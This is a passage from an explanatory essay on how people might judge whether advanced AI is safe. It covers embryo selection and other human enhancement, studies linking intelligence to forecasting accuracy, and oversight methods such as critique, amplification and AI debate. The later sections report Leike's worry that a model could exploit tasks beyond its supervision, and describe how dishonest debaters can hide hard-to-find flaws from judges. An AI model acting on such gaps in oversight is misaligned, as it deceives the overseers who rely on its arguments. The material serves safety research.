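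Even a full 7-point gain in IQ would not produce the people Yudkowsky and Soares want. If every child in a generation gained 7 points, the share with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 0.13% to 0.57%. That would provide about four times as many very able people to choose judges from, but nearly all of them would still be within the existing range of intelligence. Only a tiny fraction of parents use embryo selection.

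### What companies and regulators did

Companies sold embryo scores for disease risks for several years before they openly offered to predict intelligence. Nucleus began offering intelligence predictions in 2025, and its competitor Herasight soon followed. The blogger Scott Alexander, who disclosed a conflict of interest, reported in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* that Herasight claimed a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points. By May 2026 the companies had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, according to Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026).

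Nucleus advertised its September 2026 model as worth 14 IQ points, which was the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The company acknowledges in its technical paper that choosing the highest-scoring embryo over an average one gains half as much.

A week before that launch, the National Advertising Division, an advertising watchdog, had recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the embryo that would be the most intelligent. The watchdog found that the company's evidence hadn't established this, and Nucleus said it would appeal. Choosing embryos by score can raise the children's average IQ even if it often picks the wrong embryo in a particular family. With r at 0.44, the score would leave about four-fifths of the differences between siblings unexplained.

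In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) concluded that doctors should not yet use polygenic embryo screening for disease risks because it was unproven. Its committees declined to discuss selecting for traits such as intelligence, which they regard as outside reproductive medicine (ASRM, 2026). Parents in the United States can still buy the tests. Medindia's *Hidden Ethical & Legal Risks in IVF Embryo Selection* reports that rules differ widely in other countries, and the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* reports that no Australian company offers the tests.

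### Methods that might do more

Shulman and Bostrom thought that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over fifty years. They expected much larger changes if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could then select the best embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm within about six months, combine these into new embryos and select again. This process, called iterated embryo selection, would compress several human generations into a few years.

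If each round added 7 IQ points, five rounds would add 35 in about two and a half years. Later rounds would probably add less, because selection reduces the variation among the embryos and because the score would be less accurate for embryos unlike the people it was based on. Starting from average donors, a gain of 35 points would give an IQ of 135, and about one person in a hundred already has an IQ that high. To produce people more intelligent than Einstein, the laboratory would need exceptional donors, a more accurate score or many more rounds. It would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to their parents.

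According to the encyclopedia entry *Iterated embryo selection*, scientists have made working eggs from stem cells in mice, but the method's main obstacle is still doing this reliably in humans. In an analysis that is mostly several years old, Gwern estimated that the method was more than ten years away and that the first embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million.

Gene editing could introduce variants that the parents did not pass on. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants, and in older data that Gwern collected in *Embryo editing*, correcting one of those with the largest effects added only about half an IQ point. A gain of 15 points would therefore take at least thirty successful edits. Geneticists often know that a stretch of DNA is associated with higher scores but not which change in it is responsible, and every edit could damage the DNA somewhere else. When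 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, he had tried to alter a single gene, to make them resistant to HIV.

Some advocates hope to edit genes in adults' brains, which would avoid waiting for children to grow up. A 2023 analysis on Yudkowsky and Soares's reading list argues that this might be possible. Doctors would have to deliver many edits safely to a very large number of brain cells. Some of the gene variants may also affect the brain only while it is developing, in which case editing them in adults would be too late.

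Drugs and electrical stimulation would be much faster. A stimulant such as modafinil can keep a tired person alert during a long review, but no drug or form of stimulation has made healthy adults markedly more intelligent.

Brain implants can already let some people with paralysis control a computer, but making a healthy person reason better is a different task. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises his argument that implants are unlikely to create superintelligent people, partly because brain surgery is risky. Bostrom also thought that our eyes and ears already get information into the brain very well, so a faster connection would still leave the brain with the harder work of understanding it. An implant that did some of the reasoning itself would be another AI system, and somebody would have to judge whether it was safe.

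### Twenty years from embryo to researcher

A child whose parents chose the embryo in late 2026 would turn twenty in 2047 and would probably need several more years of training to do research. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032, when that child would be five. The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates in June 2026, using a more demanding definition. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, its median expert expected it in 2050 and its median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) in 2047. Even on these dates, the first such children would be students or junior researchers when AGI arrived.

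Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the human enhancement they propose would not be ready before AGI. They write that it is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that it can't run alongside AI development. They want governments to shut down frontier AI development first, so that many enhanced researchers would have years or decades to work on alignment.

Suppose scientists took ten years to make iterated selection work, and the children then took twenty-five years to grow up and train and another ten to solve the problem. Every country capable of building an AGI would have to pause AGI development for forty-five years. An effective treatment for adults would remove the twenty-five-year wait, so advocates remain interested in it despite the technical difficulties.

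Ordinary researchers would have those forty-five years too, so enhancement is necessary only if they would still fail. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to fail, because extra time doesn't help much if people can't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Carlsmith expects experiments to correct much of alignment research, as they do in biology, so he would have less reason to wait for enhanced people. Researchers could spend the pause experimenting on existing models and might become better judges without enhancement. AI help could also improve their judgment much sooner than biological enhancement could, if they can trust it.

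### Could enhanced people be dangerous?

An unusually intelligent person with bad aims could do more harm than an ordinary one, and a small group of them might try to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a reasonable worry. They think it is manageable if the people are visibly altruistic at the start, are enhanced slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. The first two conditions fit an adult treatment better than embryo selection, since nobody can check an embryo for altruism. An institution could still choose its judges from the enhanced children once they grew up, but it couldn't control what the others did.

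Benson-Tilsen puts more weight on wide access. He argues that most people don't want anyone to build a dangerous AGI, so a technology that made everyone more capable would help the majority restrain the few who try. If only a few people had it, they could use it to escape regulation. This is hard to combine with the small, carefully chosen team that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. A small team would be easier to supervise, but it would hold more power over everyone else, who would be less able to police it than if they were enhanced too.

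Some enhanced people would presumably work on making AI more powerful. Benson-Tilsen replies that more intelligent researchers would find it easier to see the danger. He also thinks AGI developers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from a large number of people who were obviously more able than they were. He concedes that very intelligent people can deceive themselves when they have a motive. Many highly able researchers already build frontier AI systems, and others just as able want them to stop, so high ability hasn't yet led researchers to agree.

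Another objection is that if people shouldn't trust an AI because nobody can fully analyse its reasoning, perhaps they shouldn't trust a greatly altered brain either. Nobody can read a person's aims from their neurons, and people may not be able to follow the reasoning of someone with an IQ of 300. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they want only modest enhancement. A slightly more intelligent human would have inherited the same kinds of social emotions as other people, whereas an AI trained to sound friendly may have nothing similar.

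The answer works well for a gain of 7 points, which still leaves a person well within the normal range. It is weaker for someone more intelligent than any human who has ever lived, because nobody has observed how such a person would think or what they would want. People would therefore have the least experience to justify trusting the results of the methods that could improve human judgement most. Selecting for intelligence may also affect other traits, because many genetic variants influence several traits at once. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that parents who select for one trait might unknowingly select for a disease too.

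Enhanced judges would also have to convince everyone else. If they declared an AGI safe for reasons that no ordinary person could follow, governments and the public would have to decide whether to trust them without being able to check the argument. They could look at the judges' past decisions and characters, as they do with human experts now.

### Who would get the enhancement?

The companies charge up to $50,000 for embryo screening, according to Michigan Public, and IVF costs thousands of dollars more. D'Agostino (2026) notes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't. The scores also work best for people of European ancestry, because most of the genetic data comes from them. Alexander reports that Herasight's test could cut the risk of diabetes by 47% for a European family with five embryos, but by only 29% for an African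 one.

Alexander expects the price of embryo screening to fall. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2000 and costs around $100 today, and governments might pay for screening to save on later medical care. Israel already provides free IVF. But the price of IVF in the United States has hardly fallen in twenty-five years, and women would still need weeks of hormone treatment, then surgery to remove the eggs.

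Unequal access to enhancement matters for AI safety because the judges would be deciding on a risk that everyone shares. If enhancement stayed expensive, the judges would come mostly from wealthy families in a few countries, and people elsewhere might reasonably doubt that the judges would weigh their interests equally. Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask anyone to settle this now, and they say people who reject human enhancement altogether can still join them in trying to stop frontier AI development.

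## Do more intelligent people judge hard questions better?

Nobody has tested people with enhanced intelligence on safety judgements, because no such people exist yet. The nearest evidence comes from existing differences in intelligence between people. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what extra intelligence would do, more intelligent people should be right more often about hard questions and better at noticing when they are fooling themselves. Psychologists have found fairly good support for the first prediction and very little for the second.

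### Forecasting tournaments

A forecaster, like a safety judge, turns incomplete evidence into a probability, but the forecaster learns the answer within months. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) followed 743 forecasters from the winning team over two years and 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date.

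They scored each forecast with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. A forecaster who gives 75% to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A forecaster who gave every outcome an equal chance would have scored 0.53, and the average forecaster scored 0.30.

Before the tournament, the forecasters took several tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. One was Raven's matrices, in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern. The table shows each factor's correlation with forecasting error, so a more negative number means a stronger link with accuracy.

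| Factor | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts more often | −0.49 |
| Spending longer on each question | −0.30 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Raven's matrices | −0.23 |
| All intelligence tests combined | −0.22 |
| Political knowledge | −0.22 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | −0.10 |

A correlation of 0.22 is real but small. If two of these forecasters differed by one standard deviation in intelligence, the more intelligent one would have about a 56% chance of being the more accurate, assuming that intelligence and accuracy both follow a normal curve.

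Forecasters who update their predictions do better partly because they have seen more news by then. When Mellers and colleagues scored only first forecasts, the benefit of updating disappeared, but the link between intelligence and accuracy remained. More intelligent forecasters also updated more often, so some of their advantage came through effort. The researchers assigned training and teamwork at random, so they can say that these caused the improvement in accuracy. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, which reviews the tournament, reports that training made forecasters 6% to 11% more accurate in each year.

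Ability also seemed to matter less with practice. The correlation between Raven's scores and accuracy was 0.22 on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50. The forecasters received scores for their forecasts throughout, so the less able ones may have learned from their mistakes and partly caught up.

A later tournament gave similar results. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found correlations of 0.20 to 0.22 between intelligence and accuracy among 326 forecasters. Intelligence, thinking style, knowledge, overconfidence, age, gender and education together explained only 14% of the differences in accuracy. A forecaster's record on as few as twenty questions predicted later accuracy better than any of these traits. Organisations choosing forecasters should therefore look mainly at past results, but those choosing safety judges mostly can't,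 because the judges have no such record.

### A much stronger link in broader samples

The people in these tournaments were unusually able. Mellers and colleagues required a university degree, and their volunteers did about as well as MIT students on a short test of cognitive reflection (resisting an obvious but wrong answer). When ability varies little within a group, its correlation with performance is weaker. Height is a weak predictor of who plays best in a professional basketball league, although it strongly affects who gets into one.

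Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested less selected people in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*. Among 170 participants recruited on Facebook, those who scored higher on a long battery of cognitive tests tended to make smaller forecasting errors (a correlation of −0.71). In a second study with 1,194 participants, the correlation was about −0.67. With that correlation, the higher scorer of two people whose test scores differ by one standard deviation would forecast more accurately about 74% of the time.

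A standard formula estimates what a correlation r from a selected group would be in a wider population:

corrected r = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here u is the spread of ability in the population divided by the spread in the group. If the population's spread were twice that of the tournament forecasters, the correlation of 0.23 would rise to 0.43. To reach 0.67, the population's spread would have to be nearly four times as wide, which is hard to believe, so selection probably explains only part of the gap.

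The tests and the forecasts also differed. Merkle and colleagues gave participants a battery of tests that took about 103 minutes and included tasks that resemble forecasting, such as extrapolating a number series and revising a probability on new evidence. Participants then forecast quantities by giving a range of possible values. Someone who was confused by numbers, or who clicked through without reading, would have done badly on both the tests and the forecasts. Merkle and colleagues found that most of their tests gave more information about weak performers than about strong ones. Their correlations may therefore largely show that tests can separate poor forecasters from adequate ones, whereas a company choosing safety judges needs to separate good judges from excellent ones.

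More specific skills matter too. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a preprint from an overlapping group of researchers, sensitivity to base rates (how common something is to start with) and skill at updating on evidence predicted forecasting accuracy even after the researchers allowed for general intelligence. People can learn both, at least in part. The preprint's one-hour test explains 75% of the variation in accuracy, but it includes actual forecasting questions as well as cognitive tasks, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of intelligence. About a third of superforecasters scored below the test's 75th percentile.

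### Very able people and experts

Some researchers have looked for a level above which more ability stops helping. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed thousands of Americans who did exceptionally well as children on a university entrance test. Even within the top 1%, the highest-scoring quarter later earned more doctorates and patents than the lowest-scoring quarter. Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported in 2013 that, of 320 people who had scored in about the top 1 in 10,000 before they were thirteen, 44% had a doctorate by their late thirties.

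These results are evidence against a threshold, and the best evidence that people above the usual range would achieve more. But a patent shows that someone had a new idea, and is little evidence of how often that person wrongly believed an idea would work. High scorers also get into better universities partly because of their scores, which may explain some of their achievements.

Estimates of how well general mental ability predicts job performance depend heavily on how researchers correct for studying only the applicants who were hired. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation at 0.51 after this correction. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much, and lowered the estimate to 0.31.

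A 2016 meta-analysis by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between fluid reasoning and skill in chess, where players get clear feedback. The correlation was 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. This difference resembles the fading link in the forecasting tournament, though ranked players are also a more selected group.

The training method can also change how much ability matters. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Training Gains Is Moderated by Training Strategy* reports an experiment in which fifty young adults practised a complex video game for thirty hours. People with higher fluid intelligence learned more if they always played the whole game, but intelligence had no detectable link with learning among those who also practised its parts separately. With only fifty participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest link.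 Still, it suggests that good training might give safety judges some of the benefits of greater ability.

### The bias blind spot

Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described several well-known biases to students and asked how prone they were to each, and how prone other people were. Students with higher cognitive ability had a blind spot at least as large as the other students' and often slightly larger.

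Students who showed no blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases when the researchers tested them, so these self-assessments were poor guides to performance, though an abler student might still be right to claim less bias. In 2015 Irene Scopelliti and colleagues developed a longer questionnaire and found that people's blind spots were largely unrelated to their intelligence. It is safer to conclude that ability doesn't shrink the blind spot than that it makes it worse.

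Stanovich and West also studied "myside bias", the habit of judging evidence and arguments in a way that favours what one already believes, and found that it had very little relation to intelligence. Baron (2018) argues in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* that the more important trait is actively open-minded thinking, which means looking for reasons why one might be wrong, and that it reduces overconfidence when the evidence doesn't justify confidence. This trait was one of the weaker predictors in the forecasting tournament, although Mellers and colleagues measured it with a seven-item self-report questionnaire, and people may not report such a trait accurately.

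### Reading data with a stake in the answer

Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic tested whether people who are good with numbers use that skill fairly. They gave about 1,100 Americans a small table of results. In one version, it showed whether a skin cream had helped patients with a rash:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

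People who used the cream were less likely to improve (223 of 298, or 75%) than those who did not (107 of 128, or 84%). This is easy to miss because 223 is by far the largest number, which makes the cream seem to work at a glance. More numerate participants were more likely to compare the rates correctly.

In another version, the same kind of table showed whether crime had fallen in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Participants now did better when the correct answer suited their politics. The advantage was about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the highly numerate. Kahan and colleagues suggested that numerate people do the arithmetic only when they dislike the answer the table seems to give at first glance.

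Other researchers have had mixed results with this experiment. In 2017, Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman did not reproduce the larger split among numerate people. Paul Connor and colleagues gave Western Europeans data on immigration in 2020 and found that people read it in line with their values, but found no sign that numerate people did so more. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. It now looks doubtful that ability makes this bias worse. But the case for enhanced judges requires that ability remove the bias, and these studies don't establish that.

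Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood paid some participants for correct answers and found that part of the bias went away. Some people had evidently understood the table but reported the answer they preferred. However, the people who were paid to report unwelcome results then became more biased in judging the study's credibility. A safety judge could likewise accurately report that a model failed a test and then find reasons to think the test was bad.

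### Feedback and shared errors

Greater ability can improve forecasts without reducing these biases. A group's average squared error is the square of its shared bias plus the variance of its members' estimates around their own average. Suppose a system has a 40% chance of being unsafe, but a shared optimistic assumption leads the judges to estimate 30% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their average squared error is 10² + 10² = 200. If abler judges make the same assumption but their estimates have half the standard deviation, the error falls to 10² + 5² = 125. These judges are more accurate, but their average is still 10 points too low, and an outsider could easily mistake their closer agreement for a sign that they are right.

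Feedback can expose a shared assumption. Mellers and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's argument that people develop skill only where events are regular enough to learn from and they can practise. The tournament offered both, and its scoring gave forecasters no reason to prefer one answer to another. Intelligence analysts, however, often make forecasts too vague to score. A 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues found that, despite years of experience, analysts were more easily swayed than university students by whether a risky choice was described in terms of gains or losses.

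Safety judges work in conditions closer to those of the analysts, since they may learn too late, or never, that they accepted an unsafe system. Many also have a stake in the answer, because a developer's employees may own its shares. Anthropic's condition that outside evaluators hold no equity in the company addresses this conflict. A company could apply the same rule to judges of any ability, much sooner than anyone could enhance their intelligence.

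Benson-Tilsen expects more intelligent people to see the danger of AGI more easily, and argues that understanding a danger makes it harder to deceive oneself about it. People find it easy not to worry about something abstract and twenty years away. But someone who hears that a needle has just been in a person with HIV will pull their arm back, because they know enough about viruses for the invisible danger to feel real. This argument is plausible for the general danger of AGI, but understanding would help less with a release decision in which all the tests look fine and the question is whether a hidden flaw exists. The downsides of a delay would then seem more concrete than the risk.

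### How far the evidence reaches

These findings on ability are all correlations among people who also differ in education, health and interest in the task, so raising a person's ability might not improve their judgement as much as the correlations suggest. Even if it did, a gain of 7 IQ points (just under half a standard deviation) would improve accuracy by only about a third of a standard deviation, using the strongest correlation in the second study by Merkle and colleagues.

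People far more intelligent than anyone alive today might see through errors that everyone now shares. No study of students or forecasters could rule this out, but without evidence about such people, nobody can count on it. Merkle and colleagues' tests are least informative at the top of the scale, so psychologists would first need harder tests even to compare the most able people alive today.

### A test that researchers could run now

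Researchers could test whether more intelligent people judge safety arguments better by giving many people the same set of arguments, half of them sound and half with a planted flaw. The BMJ trials provide a model for this. Each judge would first take a long reasoning test and then state how likely each argument was to be sound. The researchers could then measure false acceptance, false rejection and calibration. The sample should include people of very high ability, such as olympiad medallists, as well as working safety researchers.

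The researchers would then randomly assign judges to different conditions. Some would get training in how safety arguments fail. Some would learn the right answer after each argument, and others would never learn it. Some would earn a bonus for accuracy, while others would earn one whenever they approved a system, much as an employee gains when their company releases one.

Detecting a correlation of 0.2 between ability and accuracy would take about 200 judges by the usual statistical standards. Testing whether having a stake in the answer weakens this correlation, say from 0.3 to 0.1, would take about 360 judges in each of two groups. If all 720 judges spent an hour on each of twenty arguments, the total would be 14,400 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person. That is large for a psychology experiment, but much smaller than any programme to raise a generation of enhanced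 researchers.

The case for enhancement would be much stronger if accuracy kept rising with ability up to the top of the range, even among judges who had a stake in the answer and got no feedback. If the link disappeared under those conditions, training judges and keeping them independent would be better investments. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the set of arguments should also include real ones that convinced experts and later turned out to be wrong.

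## How could AI help a person check a system more capable than they are?

Judges can get help from AI systems now, without waiting for enhanced people to grow up. Researchers have proposed several methods that each reduce the original question to something smaller for a person to judge, such as one reported flaw or a single disputed step.

### Critique

In the simplest method, which Leike proposed for code, a second model looks for flaws in the first model's work and the person only has to confirm them. The person can still miss any flaw that the second model doesn't report.

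Critics also report flaws that don't exist, and the judge has to dismiss those. If a critic lists ten invented flaws in a sound argument, and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly confirming each one, the judge will reject the argument about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps weaker AI models judge a stronger one. The stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer. In one condition, a critic also argued that the answer was right or wrong. The critic improved the judges' verdicts in three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judges' rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Rebuttals after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference.

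In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so its opinion added little. Those judges also checked the answers much less often once they had a critic's opinion, and tended to treat the opinion itself as evidence. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and a computer could verify all the answers, which is rarely possible for safety claims.

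Leike would extend critique by training assistants in stages. People first train an assistant on tasks they can evaluate alone. They then use it to help evaluate harder tasks, train another assistant on those, and so on. For example, proving that a program has a bug may require a test case so complicated that the judge needs another assistant to check it. But the judge soon depends on assistants whose work no person can evaluate directly. Leike worried that a model might recognise a task as too hard for the current stage of supervision and conclude that it can do whatever it likes. He didn't know how people would reliably tell which stage a task belongs to.

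### Splitting the question into parts

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed splitting a question until each part is within a person's reach. Their method, iterated amplification, works like this:

1. A person who can't answer a question alone asks several easier subquestions.
2. Copies of an AI model answer the subquestions.
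3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that final answer directly.
5. The person starts again with the improved model, whose copies can handle harder subquestions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person has to work out the answer alone. Later the model imitates a person with helpers, then a person whose helpers have helpers. If each question is split into five, six levels of splitting produce 15,625 small questions (5⁶).

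Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question then splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person doesn't have to read the whole plan, but they must choose the subquestions and decide how much money reliability is worth. Christiano and colleagues want the model to learn these value judgements from how the person combines the answers.

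The method assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of the model to do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues tested the training process on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network. The model learned almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers. But a simple program split up the problems in place of a person, so, as they acknowledge, the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems.

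Small errors can also add up. If a conclusion depends on all 15,625 small answers being right, and each is right 99.99% of the time, the conclusion is reliable only about 21% of the time. An argument that still holds when a few answers are wrong is much more reliable.

Some parts of a safety question remain hard however finely people split it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether the next system is scheming. Splitting still helps if such a part is easier to judge than the whole question. But someone then has to combine the answers, whose errors may overlap, and Bowkis and colleagues think no existing method does this satisfactorily.

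### Debate

In amplification, the person relies on the model's answers to the subquestions. Debate gives a second system a reason to attack those answers.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two AI systems. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge picks the winner, and each system tries only to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

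Suppose two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to decide only whether the passport can arrive in time, without hearing every argument for and against each place, because good debaters go straight to the point that decides the matter. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has admitted that Alaska wasn't the best answer.

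Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show how much debate could help a judge. They replace the person with a procedure that can make only quick checks, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. On its own, this judge can settle only problems that are quick to solve. With a single adviser who supplies evidence, it can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly given the right evidence. With two opposing debaters, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve when its memory is limited in the same way but its time is not. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger, though nobody has proved this.

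Debate can let a judge check an answer that a single adviser could not practically prove. Suppose a board game lasts 20 moves, with ten legal options at each move, and the question is whether the first player can force a win. To prove that the answer is yes, a single adviser would have to show a winning reply to every sequence of opposing moves, and there are ten billion (10¹⁰) of those. Two debaters can instead play the game once, with the one who says yes moving first. If both play perfectly, that debater wins exactly when the first player can force a win, so the judge only has to check that the moves are legal and see who won. Computer scientists can turn any problem in PSPACE into a game of this kind with a manageable number of moves.

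Debate is particularly suited to safety claims, which may have no short proof because they cover every input. The debater arguing against such a claim only has to name one input that makes the system misbehave. If a debater that plays optimally can't name one, no such input exists.

"Optimally" means that the debaters always find the best move, however much computing that takes. No real system can do this, so Irving and colleagues call their results an analogy. Their only formal experiment used an image classifier as the judge. Two programs showed it pixels from a handwritten digit, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The dishonest program did much better when it didn't have to commit to a particular wrong digit in advance.

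### Finding one wrong step in 1,024

Suppose Alice presents an argument of 1,024 steps, where each step turns one result into the next, as in a long calculation. Bob agrees with the starting point but says the final result is wrong. The judge has time to check one step.

Alice must first state the result after step 512. If her final result is wrong, either the result at step 512 is already wrong and the first half contains an error, or it is right and the second half contains an error. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and Alice must state the result at its midpoint. Each round halves the disputed part, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 steps to one, and a million steps would take only 20 rounds. The judge then checks the one remaining step. If Alice's whole argument is correct, that step will be correct whichever halves Bob picked, and he loses.

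Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge needs to read. In their version, Alice writes out the whole calculation and Bob points to one wrong step. If the calculation has s elementary steps, each combining two binary digits into one, the judge reads at most

log₂ s + 3

binary digits. The first part tells the judge which step Bob means, and the other three digits are that step's two inputs and its output. For 1,024 steps, the total is 13. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that for every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of digits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the length of the input.

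Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the judge has to read about 20 digits for an input of a million digits. That is the minimum if the answer depends on the whole input, and long calculations may require more. For a calculation of 10¹⁸ steps, their formula gives about 63. This is still very little to read, but each digit has a definite value, whereas a person deciding whether an experiment is relevant may need to read several papers to answer that one question. The result also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and the researchers leave open whether it holds for debaters with limited computing power.

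Human judges may also not understand the argument they are judging. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater says that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1,729. The judge doesn't know what most of the words in the lemma mean. Judges can sometimes check that one statement follows from another without understanding either, but a clever debater might slip a flaw past them. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Debate can partly overcome this, since Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that it made human judges more accurate while a single adviser did not.

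### Flaws that neither side can find

Halving the argument works only if Bob knows which half contains the error. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors, but finding them may be beyond any existing computer. Alice divides the possible factors into 1,024 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob has run the quick test, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false, but he doesn't know which. If only one range contains a factor and Bob guesses which half it is in for each of the ten rounds, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim.

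Bob could win this debate by showing the judge his test, but many real arguments can't be settled that way. Barnes and Christiano found this problem when people acted as debaters and judges, and in *Debate update* they called it the obfuscated arguments problem. Dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, according to BlueDot Narrated's audio version of the post. Barnes and Christiano had no fix, and thought the problem might also limit amplification.

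The judge can't solve this by believing Bob whenever he says there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could make the same objection to a correct argument, and no long argument would ever pass. But if the judge accepts every argument in which Bob can't find a flaw, Alice can win with false arguments.

Alice could write out her whole argument in steps that a person can check, so that Bob never has to guess where to look. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written this way may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when a version that another AI could check is short. Debaters split up arguments to avoid writing them out in full.

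### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob a different task. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true, without having to say which is false. Alice must then pick one and argue that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picks until they reach one that a person can judge. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

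In the prime number example, Bob can spread his doubt across all 1,024 ranges. Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong, which she can't reliably do because she doesn't know where the factor is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can choose suitable probabilities with not much more computing power than Alice uses.

However, Bob can also spread doubt over a correct argument. An honest Alice can defeat him only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. If she can't find a stable way to split her claim into parts that she can solve, the procedure rejects the claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety, since a lack of stability doesn't lead the procedure to accept false claims.

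An earlier preprint of their paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed it. Even in the corrected version, Bob's guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Alice might still win with a few false answers, and one could be the claim that a system is safe.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this weakness with a simpler procedure whose guarantee applies to every question. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one part to dispute. The paper's example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it.

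Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers are correct and support her, and says that 66 do. If most don't, then at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can check papers from the 66 at random, and each pick has at least a one in four chance of being a false one. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support her, she may be wrong about just one, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new procedure lets Bob win by pointing out that a single error would overturn her argument.

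| Papers Alice says support her, out of 99 | Fewest she must be wrong about if her claim is false | Chance that one random pick finds a false one | Chance that ten independent picks all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 0.7% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 5% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 82% |

The claim that a paper is correct may itself need splitting into parts. If Bob has a one in four chance of choosing a false part at each of five levels, he chooses one at every level in one debate out of 1,024 (4⁵). Catching Alice 99% of the time would take about 4,700 debates, each ending in a human judgement. That is still far fewer than the 9.5 billion or so judgements needed to check everything with 99 parts at every level.

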